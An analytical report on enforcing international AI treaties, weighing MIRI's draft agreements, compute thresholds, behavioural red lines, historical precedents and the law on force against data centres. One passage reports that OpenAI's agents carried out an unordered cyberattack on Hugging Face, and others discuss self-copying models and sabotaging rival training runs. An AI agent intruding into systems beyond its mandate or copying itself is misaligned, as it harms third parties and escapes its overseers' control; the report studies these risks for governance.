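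Others doubt that an agency could do its job. Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, told Lenta.ru in October 2026 that an AI version of the IAEA was unlikely because the spread of the technology is so hard to control. MIRI's figures support him to some extent. Its drafters estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year, and their agreement leaves clusters of up to sixteen top chips unmonitored. At that rate, work that needs sixteen of those chips today would need less than one after three years. A council that can inspect each country twenty times a year would face far more suspects than it could check.

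MIRI proposes banning research that makes AI more efficient, as well as large training runs. The drafters call restricting research "normally a bad idea" but see no alternative. The research ban would greatly widen the council's task, since a few researchers with ordinary computers can be much harder to find than a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, call the level of computing at which a control stops working its "enforcement breaking point". They argue that there has been no structured way to tell which proposals can be enforced and where they would fail first.

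The tools for checking large data centres are not ready either. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the main international proposals depend on technology that does not yet work well enough, such as meters built into chips and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model. This is a good argument against relying on automatic monitoring in the next few years, but a weaker one against having any agency at all, because the MIRI agreement would start with inspectors who have physical access to the chips.

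The American alternative, in which each government regulates its own companies, needs none of this technology. Under it, Brazil could complain only to the US government, which could decide for itself whether to investigate.

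## Should AI threats be listed in advance or judged case by case?

A list of threats made in advance works best as a trigger for inspections and other low-stakes responses. When the response could start a war, somebody has to judge each case. Governments have tried since 1919 to write rules that would make a response automatic, but they have usually kept the right to decide whether a rule applied. AI adds a further difficulty because a fixed technical limit becomes less accurate every year.

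### Automatic sanctions in the League of Nations

Members of the League of Nations promised to take serious disputes to arbitration, a court or the League's Council before going to war. Under Article 16 of the League's founding treaty, reprinted in the U.S. State Department's *The Covenant of the League of Nations (Art. 1 to 26)*, a member that broke these promises by going to war was automatically considered to have committed an act of war against all the others. The other members then had to cut off trade, finance and personal contact with it immediately.

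Article 16 of the League of Nations Covenant did not say who would decide whether a state had breached it. *Economic Sanctions and International Security*, a law review article from the 1920s, describes the argument that followed. Edvard Beneš of Czechoslovakia thought that only the Council could decide, and an Italian delegate warned that letting each state choose when to start a blockade would be dangerous. The Dutch and British delegates wanted governments to judge for themselves. Small countries also worried about the consequences of taking part. Sweden pointed out that a great power under blockade might occupy a weaker neighbour to protect its trade.

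In October 1921 the League's Assembly resolved that each member should decide for itself whether a breach had occurred. The Council could recommend a plan and a starting date, but the members rejected a proposal to let it "fix" the date. A government that recognised a breach was still obliged to act, so the easiest way to avoid the duty was not to recognise one. The Assembly also proposed an amendment, which never came into force, that would have had the Council give an opinion on whether a breach had occurred, without counting the votes of the countries at war.

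The trigger for Article 16 was also narrow. When Japan seized Manchuria in 1931, neither Japan nor China declared war, and the League did not apply the article.

### Four days to decide who was being attacked

In 1923 a League of Nations committee drafted a Treaty of Mutual Assistance, which Benjamin Ferencz reprints in *Defining International Aggression*. Once fighting had begun, the League's Council would have four days to decide which countries were "the objects of aggression", and members would promise to accept its decision. The Council could then impose sanctions, set the number of troops each assisting country would send and appoint a commander. It would have to be unanimous, not counting the votes of the countries at war.

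The draft set a deadline but gave no definition of aggression. The League's military advisers thought it impossible "even in theory" to say what counted as aggression in modern warfare, according to a commentary that Ferencz also reprints.

The draft also allowed the Council to act before any fighting. A country could complain that another had more weapons than the treaty allowed, or that its policy or preparations were aggressive. If the Council saw "reasonable ground for thinking that a menace of aggression has arisen", it could use nearly all the same measures. An AI treaty could work similarly. If one country exceeded a measurable limit, another could complain, and a council would then judge whether there was a danger.

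*The Search for World Peace* collects governments' comments on the draft. Finland argued that naming the victim was only a statement of fact, so a majority should be enough, and that requiring unanimity might amount to "a denial of justice". Australia doubted that the Council could agree within four days, or at all. Finland's argument is good when one country's army is plainly inside another, but weaker when both sides claim the same land. Britain rejected the draft in July 1924, and it never became a treaty.

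Under the Geneva Protocol, which the Assembly approved that October, a country that had refused arbitration would instead be presumed the aggressor if war broke out, unless the Council unanimously decided otherwise. Disagreement in the Council would no longer protect the attacker. Britain rejected this too, and the protocol never took effect. In a 1928 memorandum, also in Ferencz's collection, Nicolas Politis described the League's guarantees as "left indefinite in their principle and uncertain in their application".

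Italy invaded Ethiopia on 3 October 1935. Four days later, every Council member except Italy agreed that it had gone to war in breach of its promises. The Council met the deadline proposed in 1923, although no treaty required it to. Two things made this easier: Italy had been sending troops to the region for months, and the dispute had been before the League since January. About fifty members of the Assembly supported the finding.

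The sanctions that began in November covered arms, loans, imports from Italy and some raw materials, but not oil. Britain and France did not want to drive Mussolini into a wider war or an alliance with Germany, and they left the Suez Canal open to his ships. Italian troops took Addis Ababa in May 1936, and the League lifted the sanctions in July. The members had reached a correct finding quickly, but the governments that mattered most were unwilling to accept the risks of an effective response.

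### Dangerous and safe atomic work

In March 1946 the US government published the Acheson–Lilienthal report, a plan for the international control of atomic energy. Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, chaired the committee responsible, and David Lilienthal led its advisers, who included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. The advisers doubted that inspectors could police rival national programmes, because the same plants could serve peaceful or military purposes.

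The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed dividing nuclear work into dangerous and safe activities. An international authority would own or control the dangerous ones, such as mining uranium, enriching it and producing plutonium. Countries could carry out safe activities, such as medical research with radioactive tracers, under much lighter supervision. An enrichment plant run by a national government would then be a violation whatever its purpose, so inspectors would only have to find the plant, not prove that the government wanted a bomb.

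The Acheson-Lilienthal Report expected the line between dangerous and safe activities to move as science advanced, and it rightly proposed that the authority be able to revise it. The report had classed some reactors as safe partly on the belief that fuel could be "denatured", or altered so that it was of little use in a bomb. Within weeks, government scientists qualified that claim, and in 1962 the United States exploded a device made with plutonium of a grade once thought unsuitable for weapons.

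Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to present the plan to the UN, added a demand for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment". The offences he listed included possessing an atomic bomb illegally, seizing the authority's plants and running a dangerous project without a licence. Under his proposal, no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment. The Soviet Union refused to give up its veto and wanted the United States to destroy its bombs first. In December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission endorsed the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan never took effect.

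Acheson thought that Baruch's demand added nothing useful, because punishing a great power that had seized the plants would mean war under any voting rule. In the original plan, a seizure served mainly to warn other countries and give them time to prepare. Acheson's point still applies to AI, since defining violations in a treaty in advance does not make war against a violator any less dangerous.

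### The limits in MIRI's drafts

MIRI's two drafts use the amount of computing in a training run to separate dangerous AI work from safe work. They ban runs above 10^24 FLOP, require reporting, approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and exempt smaller ones. Further training of an existing model has a lower limit of 10^23 FLOP, because developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the main limit by mid-2025. Many of these models are publicly available and cannot be recalled, but a treaty could still restrict how much anyone improves them.

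*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* explains its training limits in terms of sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, the largest group that may stay unmonitored. These chips would need about a week to reach the lower limit of 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach the upper limit of 10^24. A hobbyist is therefore unlikely to cross the lower limit by accident, and a secret developer would reach the upper one slowly. The ban would have covered DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the best available in August 2025, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train.

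The drafters would rather limit what a model can do, but they say nobody can confidently predict its abilities before training, so they limit computing power as a proxy. A very large model that only forecasts the weather might exceed the limit without being dangerous, and the drafts let officials exempt medical technology, self-driving cars and other uses they consider safe.

Under Article II, unauthorised AI development that exceeds the limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". Someone who trained a weather model above the limits without permission would therefore be treated as trying to build a system that could destroy humanity. The presumption works like the Acheson–Lilienthal division did for enrichment plants. But the 1924 protocol let the Council overturn its presumption, and neither MIRI draft specifies how a developer could overturn this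 one.

Governments can still disagree about whether a numerical limit has been broken. The drafters cite the 1974 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. In the 1980s the US government relied on seismic readings to accuse the Soviet Union of probable violations. But the rock under the Soviet test site carried shock waves better than the rock in Nevada, so the American method had overestimated the size of the explosions. A 1988 study for Congress found no good evidence that the Soviet Union had broken the limit. The two governments had also agreed that one or two slight, accidental breaches a year would not count as violations. An AI treaty with such a strong presumption needs a similar margin for error.

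### How quickly would a fixed limit wear out?

At the threefold annual gain in efficiency that MIRI's drafters assume, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP when the treaty begins would soon become much easier to reproduce:

| Years after the treaty begins | FLOP needed for the same ability | Rule that applies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10^24 | At the ceiling |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | Approval and monitoring |
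| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | Approval and monitoring |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | Approval and monitoring |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | Approval and monitoring |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^21 | None |

The model would drop below the monitoring limit after about four years and two months. By then, the sixteen unmonitored chips could do in a week what would have taken them two years at the start. Progress may also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of average progress.

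MIRI's proposed treaty, published on the If Anyone Builds It website, lists five kinds of restricted research, including more efficient training methods, training spread across ordinary computers and better AI chips. Officials would decide which research in these categories to ban and which only to monitor, and they could propose changes to the categories, so even a detailed list would leave them a lot of discretion.

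Both drafts also let the director-general immediately change the computing limits, the size of unmonitored chip clusters and the boundaries of restricted research if waiting would be a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. Approval takes a majority of the members voting under the ISIA treaty, but either country can block it under the US–China agreement. The US–China text also gives each country a general veto over the technical staff's decisions, so it is unclear whether a change would stay in force for the thirty days if one country objected.

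The thirty-day power is a sensible way to deal with a sudden discovery, but it is less suited to steady progress. To keep pace with a threefold annual improvement, the limits would have to fall by about 9% every month, and each reduction would need the council's approval to last. If the council could not agree, the old limits would return even though they had become too generous. A treaty could instead lower the limits on a fixed schedule unless the council voted to stop, so that deadlock would leave the stricter rule in place. The schedule might be too strict if progress slowed, but developers would then have a reason to bring the council evidence of the slowdown.

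### Red lines for behaviour

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, an appeal launched in September 2025, asks governments to agree on "clear and verifiable" limits that no AI developer may cross. It also calls for strong enforcement and an agreement by the end of 2026. On 1 December 2026, ministers in Brussels were still calling for the launch of a global agreement, so governments were almost certain to miss that deadline.

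The appeal does not list the red lines, but Chinese and Western scientists who met in Beijing in March 2024 had already proposed some. For example, they said no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without human approval, or independently carry out cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or comparable harm.

Limits on a model's behavior do not become outdated as training becomes more efficient. A model that copies itself onto a stranger's computer violates a ban on self-copying whether it took 10^21 or 10^25 FLOP to train. Such limits also identify the danger more directly than limits on training compute do, and they are easier to explain to voters.

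A rule can restrict what an AI model is able to do or what it does. If the rule restricts ability, inspectors have to test the model, and a model that doesn't show the ability in testing may still have it. If it restricts conduct, the evidence can be much better, but the international body has to wait until something has gone wrong. A limit on computing can stop a project before there is a finished model to test.

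The break-in at Hugging Face shows that behavioural limits still need interpretation. OpenAI's agents carried out a cyberattack that nobody had ordered, but the company they attacked coped with it. Whether the attack crossed the Beijing line depends on what counts as "serious" harm. Governments could remove the word and prohibit any unauthorised intrusion, but then an agent that opened one file by mistake would cross the same line as one that shut down a power grid. That would be acceptable if the only consequence were an investigation.

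### NATO and the African Union

NATO members have deliberately avoided a list. In 2014 they declared that a cyberattack could lead them to invoke Article 5, under which they treat an armed attack on one member as an attack on all. They said they would decide "on a case-by-case basis". In 2021 they added that several smaller attacks might together amount to an armed attack.

An attacker cannot plan to stay just below an unpublished threshold, but the victim does not know where the threshold is either. All 32 NATO members have to agree before the alliance invokes Article 5. Albania, a member, considered asking its allies to invoke it after the Iranian cyberattack of 2022 but decided against it.

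NATO has invoked Article 5 only once. It did so the day after the attacks of 11 September 2001, on the condition that they were shown to have come from abroad, and confirmed the decision on 2 October after American officials presented their evidence. A body responding to AI threats could use the same two steps. A provisional finding could require a company to preserve its logs and suspend a test, while more serious measures would wait for confirmation.

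The African Union lists its grounds for military intervention in advance. Its founding treaty of 2000 gives it the right to intervene in a member state in "grave circumstances, namely: war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity". Its assembly of heads of state and government must approve each intervention. In 2003 the assembly adopted an amendment, promoted by Libya, that would add "a serious threat to legitimate order" to the list. Critics pointed out that a government could use these words to call in foreign troops against its own protesters. The amendment needs ratification by two-thirds of the members and had not entered into force two decades later.

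The African Union's list has not made intervention automatic. In December 2015, as political killings spread in Burundi, the Union's Peace and Security Council approved a force of 5,000 troops and gave the government four days to accept it. If Burundi refused, the council would recommend intervention on the listed grounds. Burundi refused, and a month later the assembly decided to send a delegation instead of the troops. The attempt to widen the list shows how one vague addition can undo the protection that specific wording provides. An AI treaty that listed self-copying models and attacks on power grids would lose most of that protection if it also listed "other serious threats to digital order".

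### What a mistake would cost

Whether to respond to a suspected threat depends on the probability that it is real and on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Suppose missing a dangerous project does harm L and acting against a harmless one does harm C. If p is the probability that a project is dangerous, the expected harm is p × L from waiting and (1 − p) × C from responding. Responding is better when p is greater than C/(C + L). This assumes that the response always works and does no extra damage when the project is dangerous.

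The probability is easy to overestimate. Imagine that 1 AI project in 1,000 is dangerous, and that a test detects 95% of the dangerous ones but also raises a false alarm for 2% of the harmless ones. These numbers are invented, but they show how rare dangers produce false alarms. Among 100,000 projects, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 95 | 5 | 100 |
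| Harmless | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |
| Total | 2,093 | 97,907 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 2,093 flagged projects, or about 4.5%, are dangerous. If a missed threat is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the body should respond whenever the probability of danger is above 1%, so a flag is enough to act on. If a missed threat is only nine times as bad, the probability must exceed 10%, and a flag alone is not enough.

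The same flag can therefore justify one response and not another. An inspection that finds nothing takes some time and perhaps exposes a few trade secrets, so C is small. Bombing a data centre that turns out to be harmless could kill people and start a war with a nuclear power. If that mistake would do as much harm as missing a real threat, the body would need to be more than 50% sure that the threat was real before bombing.

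An inspection also provides more evidence. If inspectors checked all 2,093 flagged projects with a second test that had the same error rates, it would flag about 90 of the dangerous projects and 40 of the harmless ones. About 69% of the projects flagged by both tests would then be dangerous. This holds only if the two tests make unrelated mistakes. If both flag the same harmless behaviour, the second adds very little evidence, so anyone considering force would need a different kind, such as the developer's own records.

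The least certain number in the example is the assumption that 1 project in 1,000 is dangerous. If the share were 1 in 100, a flagged project would have a 32% chance of being dangerous, but if it were 1 in 10,000, the chance would be 0.5%. Nobody knows the true figure, since no AI project has yet caused a catastrophe. A government that trusts its own companies and another that fears them could reasonably disagree about how to respond to the same test result.

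Those who expect human extinction would object that L is far larger than these ratios suggest. If a missed threat did more than about 20,000 times as much harm as a false alarm, the body should stop even the 97,907 projects that passed the test, because 5 of them are dangerous. This is a fair argument for a general ban like the one MIRI proposes, if one accepts MIRI's estimate of the danger. It is a weaker argument for military action, because C would be enormous too if that action led to nuclear war.

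A listed event should therefore be enough to start an inspection. If a developer exceeds a computing limit or reports a break-in by one of its AI agents, inspectors could go in without a vote, and a mistake would do little harm. Sanctions should require a judgement about the particular project, and force should require much stronger evidence. MIRI's drafts nearly reverse this order. The council has to vote before inspectors can visit a suspected site, but a single government may take Protective Actions if it believes there is "credible evidence" of a project aimed at superintelligence. The drafts describe these actions as a last resort and require them to be necessary and proportionate. But Article II presumes that a project exceeding the limits without permission is aimed at superintelligence, so the government would not need separate evidence of that aim.

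## Does declaring a threat permit the use of force?

No, the UN Charter's ban on force still applies after the Security Council finds a threat to the peace. A state may use force against another without its consent only if the Council also authorises force or the state is defending itself. Governments have nevertheless justified wars against Iraq and Iran by citing an old authorisation or a very broad idea of self-defence. MIRI's drafts would let a single government attack an AI project before any council had found a violation.

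### Findings, recommendations and authorisations

On 2 August 1990, the day Iraq invaded Kuwait, the Security Council found a breach of the peace and told Iraq to leave. Kuwait could defend itself and ask others for help, but the finding gave no state any further right to use force. On 29 November, in Resolution 678, the Council authorised the states helping Kuwait to use "all necessary means" if Iraq had not left by 15 January 1991.

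The Council can also recommend action. In June 1950 it recommended that UN members help South Korea repel the North's invasion. No government had to send troops, but those that did could cite the Council's approval as well as South Korea's right of self-defence.

A recommendation from any other body carries much less legal weight. If the council in one of MIRI's drafts recommended bombing a data centre, the bombing would still need a basis in the Charter, which prevails over other treaties. Any use of force in response to a non-compliance finding by the IAEA's Board would also need a basis in the Charter.

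### How early can a state defend itself?

Many governments take Article 51 literally and accept self-defence only after an armed attack has begun. Others, including the United States and Britain, believe a state may strike first if an attack is imminent. They often cite the *Caroline*, a steamer that British forces destroyed in American waters in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, replied that the need for self-defence had to be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

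Far fewer governments accept force against a danger that may be years away. In 2004 a panel appointed by UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan accepted strikes against imminent attacks but wanted the Security Council to deal with more distant threats. The panel feared that letting one state act alone against such a threat would allow every state to do the same.

The closest precedent for an attack on an unfinished AI project is probably Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981. Israel argued that Iraq would use the reactor to make nuclear weapons and that bombing it after it started up would spread radiation. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack but imposed no sanctions.

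Some lawyers would replace imminence with a test of whether the state has reached its last chance to prevent the attack. That test fits fears about superintelligence better, because a finished system might be impossible to stop. But a government can only recognise its last chance if it knows roughly when that chance will end, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* concedes that the point of no return is unclear.

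Self-defence also requires an attack. A developer who loses control of a model has not decided to attack anyone, so the danger is more like that of an unsafe nuclear power station, which neighbouring states have no recognised right to bomb.

### Iraq and the revived authorisation

Britain and the United States based their legal case for the 2003 invasion of Iraq mainly on Resolution 678. Just Security, an online law journal, stresses that the United States did not rely on preventive self-defence, although many people believe it did.

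The argument began with Resolution 678, which had authorised force to restore peace in the region as well as to free Kuwait. Resolution 687, which set the ceasefire terms in April 1991, suspended that authorisation on condition that Iraq gave up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. In Resolution 1441, of November 2002, the Council found Iraq in "material breach" of its obligations and offered it a final opportunity to comply. According to the argument, the authorisation revived when Iraq failed to do so.

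Opponents replied that the Council had made the ceasefire and only the Council could end it. They also cited the sponsors' promise that Resolution 1441 would not lead to war automatically. Supporters pointed out that the Council had agreed only to meet and "consider" the situation after a new breach, not to decide on it, and that France and Russia had failed to get stronger wording.

Britain's attorney general, Peter Goldsmith, privately advised on 7 March 2003 that there was a reasonable case for revival but that a further resolution would be the safest legal course. Ten days later he told Parliament that the authority to use force existed, without mentioning those doubts. Elizabeth Wilmshurst, a Foreign Office lawyer, resigned because she considered the war illegal.

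The opponents had the better argument. If a breach could revive the authorisation without a Council decision, each government could judge for itself whether a twelve-year-old permission still applied. Resolution 678 had no expiry date, and the United States or Britain could have vetoed any attempt to repeal it. Investigators later found no stockpiles of the banned weapons.

### Libya and the protection of civilians

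In March 2011 Muammar Gaddafi's troops were advancing on rebel-held Benghazi. In Resolution 1973, the Security Council found that the situation in Libya was a threat to the peace and authorised "all necessary measures" to protect civilians. Ten members voted in favour, and Brazil, China, Germany, India and Russia abstained. The resolution excluded a foreign occupation force but set no end date.

Air strikes stopped the advance within days, but NATO's campaign continued until rebels killed Gaddafi in October. The leaders of the United States, Britain and France wrote in April that their mandate was not to remove him by force, but that they could not imagine a future for Libya with him in power. They argued that civilians would remain in danger as long as his forces could attack them, so NATO could strike tanks and command centres anywhere in the country.

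Russia and others accused NATO of using the resolution to change the government. In 2016 a British parliamentary committee also concluded that the campaign had drifted from protecting civilians into regime change. The resolution's wording was broad enough to cover many of the strikes. But it is much harder to see how NATO was protecting civilians when it bombed in support of a rebel assault on Sirte, Gaddafi's home town, where many residents supported him.

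The dispute also affected the Security Council's response to Syria. When Russia and China vetoed a draft resolution that October, Russia's ambassador cited Libya. An authorisation to stop a dangerous AI project could cause a similar dispute unless it named the facilities it covered and expired on a fixed date.

### Israel, the United States and Iran in June 2025

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, missile forces and military leaders on 13 June 2025, the day after the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance. The finding gave Israel a useful political argument but no legal permission, because the Board cannot authorise force. The Board had also not yet reported the matter to the Security Council.

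Israel defended its attack on Iran by arguing that it faced an imminent threat to its existence and was using its last opportunity to stop it. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said Iran might be able to produce a nuclear weapon within a few months, or perhaps a year. Israel also claimed to be in a continuing conflict with Iran, which had fired missiles at it twice in 2024. Iran called the attack aggression and denied that it wanted a nuclear weapon. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build one.

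The United States bombed Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 22 June. It told the Council that it had acted in collective self-defence and to eliminate Iran's nuclear programme, and it reserved the right to respond to future "threats of attacks" (the US Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 June 2025 from the Chargé d’affaires a.i* (2025)). Iran then fired missiles at an American air base in Qatar and called this self-defence too (Iran International's *Iran tells UN its strike on US base in Qatar was defensive* (2025)).

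Collective self-defence means helping the victim of an armed attack, so the American legal case depended largely on the Israeli one. If Israel had no right to strike first, Iran was entitled to respond in proportion, and the United States could not lawfully join in to stop that response. Just Security quotes the principle that a state's capacity to destroy another does not by itself justify defensive force. Iran did not yet have a nuclear weapon, so a claim based on its nuclear programme alone was even weaker.

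### The second war on Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. In a report to Congress, the White House (2026) said the threat had become "untenable", a word with no established legal meaning. Its stated aims included protecting American forces, defending Israel and keeping ships moving through the Strait of Hormuz.

Waltz (2026), the American ambassador to the UN, made the legal case for attacking Iran in a letter to the Security Council on 10 March. He claimed self-defence, accused Iran of refusing to negotiate in good faith and mentioned its nuclear and missile programmes. The Greek newspaper Proto Thema reported that he also listed past attacks by Iran and its allies, going back to the hostage crisis at the American embassy in Tehran. Finucane (2026), a former State Department lawyer, argued in *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* that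 the letter failed to identify a legal basis for the attack.

The campaign group DAWN (2026) applied Webster's test and concluded that the United States had failed it. Troops had been gathering for weeks, and the day before the strikes, Oman's mediator had described a breakthrough in the talks. The group also cited a Pentagon briefing in which officials acknowledged that Iran had not planned to attack American forces unless Israel struck first.

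In April the State Department's legal adviser, Reed Rubinstein, gave a different justification, describing the operation as "the latest round of an ongoing international armed conflict" (statement reproduced in Jewish Virtual Library's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law*, 2026). He argued that there was therefore no need to ask whether an Iranian attack was imminent, according to DZRH's *US legal adviser says Iran war justified by Tehran's aggression over decades*. Just Security called the statement "legally unpersuasive and analytically confused".

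Lawfire's *Three independent justifications for the U.S./Israeli operations against Iran* (2026) defends this reasoning and cites Brian Egan, an Obama-era legal adviser. But in the passage it quotes, Egan was discussing armed groups, which may attack repeatedly over many years. The fighting between Iran and the United States and Israel had stopped in June 2025, eight months before the new strikes. If the conflict had continued through that pause, either side could lawfully have resumed bombing at any time. Two AI powers that regularly hack each other might use the same argument to justify an air strike on a data centre.

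The Security Council never judged the attack on Iran. In March it adopted Resolution 2817, which had 136 co-sponsors, condemned Iran's retaliation against neighbouring countries and affirmed Qatar's right of self-defence, according to *Qatar Sends Ninth Identical Letter to UN, UNSC Regarding Iranian Aggression* (2026) from Qatar's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Iran complained that the Council had not named the United States and Israel as aggressors, according to *Iran calls on US to end aggression, lift maritime blockade* in the Tehran Times. The United States could have vetoed any such finding.

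A ceasefire began on 8 April, but Iran complained of widespread new American attacks in July (Iran International, *Iran asks UN Security Council to act over US strikes*, 2026). In November, Iran put the death toll from both wars at more than 5,000 (Mehr News, *Tehran denounces Washington's unprovoked attack against Iran*).

The UN sanctions committee was paralysed when the IAEA finally referred Iran to the Council in September (Kossaify, 2026, *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*). Grossi told the Council in October that his agency had seen no attempt to repair the bombed sites but still could not verify what had happened to Iran's highly enriched uranium, according to the Bulgarian news site Actualno. The air strikes had damaged the facilities and caused the inspectors to lose access. An attack on a data centre might leave similar uncertainty,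 since the attacker would not know whether someone had already copied the model elsewhere.

### When MIRI's drafts would allow an attack

Article XII is almost identical in MIRI's two drafts. It lets any member state take Protective Actions, which may include cyber sabotage, chip seizures and military strikes. The target can be a government or a private group, inside or outside the agreement.

Under Article XII, a state may act if it has "credible evidence" that someone is conducting, or "imminently intends to conduct", prohibited activities aimed at superintelligence. Webster's test required an imminent attack, but Article XII requires only that the AI development be imminent. The attacking state also decides for itself whether its evidence is credible.

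No council has to find a violation first. The drafters accept that no agreement can stop a state that feels threatened from acting. They also think that an explicit threat deters better than a hidden one and lets them add limits. These are fair points. The UN Charter also lets a state defend itself before the Security Council meets, but other governments can usually see whether an armed attack has taken place, while they may have no way to check intelligence about a secret training run.

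The action must be "necessary and proportionate" to prevent the prohibited work. The state should not bomb a data centre if cutting its power would be enough. But a government that believes humanity may die could consider almost any damage proportionate. The duty to minimise harm to civilians is also weak, since it applies only "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". The laws of war would still forbid attacks that cause excessive civilian harm.

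Force is supposed to be a last resort. States should normally try sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council first, but they can skip these steps in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". Article XII describes the threat from superintelligence as fast-moving, so a government could claim this exception in nearly every case. Even without the exception, governments may disagree about whether diplomacy has failed, as they did over the talks with Iran.

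### Limits on the attack itself

The acting state must publish its targets, its purpose and the conditions under which it commits to stop. It can delay the statement for security reasons and does not have to publish its evidence. The statement would still be more precise than the American explanations of the 2026 war, because other governments could compare the stated targets with what the state bombed.

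Article XII also forbids using an attack as a pretext for changing the regime, taking territory or seizing resources. Resolution 1973 contained no such ban on regime change. A state might still argue that a government determined to build superintelligence would try again, and that only removing that government could end the threat.

The action must end if the coalition certifies that the dangerous work has stopped, if somebody verifies that the chips are gone, or if the attacking state decides that the danger has passed. Under the US–China agreement, the United States could veto the certification that would end its own campaign. One clause of the treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website relies on verification by "AIAI", a body that the treaty does not define.

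Member states also promise not to treat a "measured" Protective Action as provocation or aggression, and not to retaliate. The promise covers only actions that meet Article XII's requirements, so a country whose data centre had been attacked could deny that the attack met them. Neither China nor the United States seems likely to keep such a promise while the other is bombing its territory.

### Could Washington or Beijing be found guilty of misuse?

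The Executive Council reviews each Protective Action afterwards. If it finds that an action was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted, it can use the same remedies as for other violations.

In the two-member version, the United States and China could each block any finding, including one of misuse against itself. If they attacked a third country together, neither would have a reason to condemn the operation.

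Neither country is likely to receive a finding of misuse unless it agrees to that finding. A third country that is harmed can complain, but it is guaranteed only a reply. Either of the two countries could still publicly denounce the other or threaten to leave the agreement.

The ISIA's fifteen-member Executive Council could find the United States responsible by majority vote and would report its review to the conference of all the treaty's members. The remedies would still be a poor fit because they do not explicitly include compensation for the country that was attacked.

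### Would the promise bind states outside the agreement?

Under a basic rule of international law, a treaty cannot impose duties on a state that has not accepted them. A non-member could therefore call a Protective Action an act of aggression, ask its allies for help and claim the right to defend itself. Its allies would be free to respond unless they had joined the agreement.

Article XII refers to non-members acting "in violation of" the agreement's articles, but a state cannot violate a treaty that does not bind it. The drafters rely instead on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which again raises the dispute over whether a state may use force in self-defence before it is attacked.

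Members have at least given some form of consent in advance. African Union members similarly accepted intervention against genocide and other grave crimes, but the heads of state must approve each case. It is doubtful that states can consent so broadly to future attacks by individual governments, because the ban on aggression is one of the few rules that states cannot set aside by treaty. The Charter also requires regional organisations to have the Council's authorisation when they use force as enforcement, and it would be odd if a worldwide AI coalition had more freedom.

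A country that leaves the agreement would have to give twelve months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters, and it would remain a possible target. To support keeping it a target, the drafters cite Resolution 1718, which the Security Council adopted after North Korea had left the non-proliferation treaty and tested a nuclear bomb. But that resolution imposed sanctions and did not let any single state attack, and the Council adopted it under powers that bound North Korea as a UN member.

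The drafters also cite as precedents the June 2025 strikes, the Stuxnet computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, and the American and British bombing of Iraq in 1998. These show that states sometimes use force against weapons programmes, but not that the law allows it. The United States and Britain defended the 1998 bombing partly with an earlier version of the revival argument.

### Deterrence by sabotage

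In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, propose relying on deterrence instead of a treaty council. They expect any state that tries to dominate others through AI to face sabotage by its rivals. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, and believe the leading powers are already close to it.

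"Superintelligence Strategy" describes how rivals would start by spying on an AI project and might then corrupt its training or hack its power and cooling systems. If that failed, they could bomb the data centre. The paper recommends that governments agree on which steps count as escalation, build large data centres away from cities, and be open enough that nobody panics over a harmless project.

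Under MAIM, rivals don't have to agree on a finding, because each government decides for itself. But a state must act before the system is finished, using uncertain evidence about how dangerous the project is. If it waits too long, the threat fails, and if it acts too early, it may start a war over an ordinary commercial model. The United States and the Soviet Union, by contrast, deterred each other by threatening to retaliate after a nuclear attack, which neither could have missed.

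The legal objections also remain. Stealing files may be ordinary espionage, and quietly spoiling a training run might fall below the threshold for force, but bombing a data centre would cross it. MAIM also gives weaker countries little protection. Without good hackers and long-range missiles, they would have to accept whatever their stronger neighbours built, while those neighbours could stop their projects.

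### Would a shared fear be enough?

Katzke and Futerman (2024) think in *The Manhattan Trap* that strong enforcement may be largely unnecessary. The usual argument for racing to build superintelligence is that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage. If this is true, they argue, a race is extremely dangerous. Rivals might attack the leading project because a finished system could make their nuclear deterrents useless, and the winner might lose control of the system. Even a controlled system could give its owners enough power to end democracy at home.

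States would then prefer mutual restraint to racing, as long as they believed that others would hold back too. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. The numbers in the paper illustrate one government's payoffs:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Government holds back | 10 | 0 |
| Government races | 2 | 1 |

(Read in the usual way, the paper's own table swaps the 0 and the 2, but its text describes the situation shown here.)

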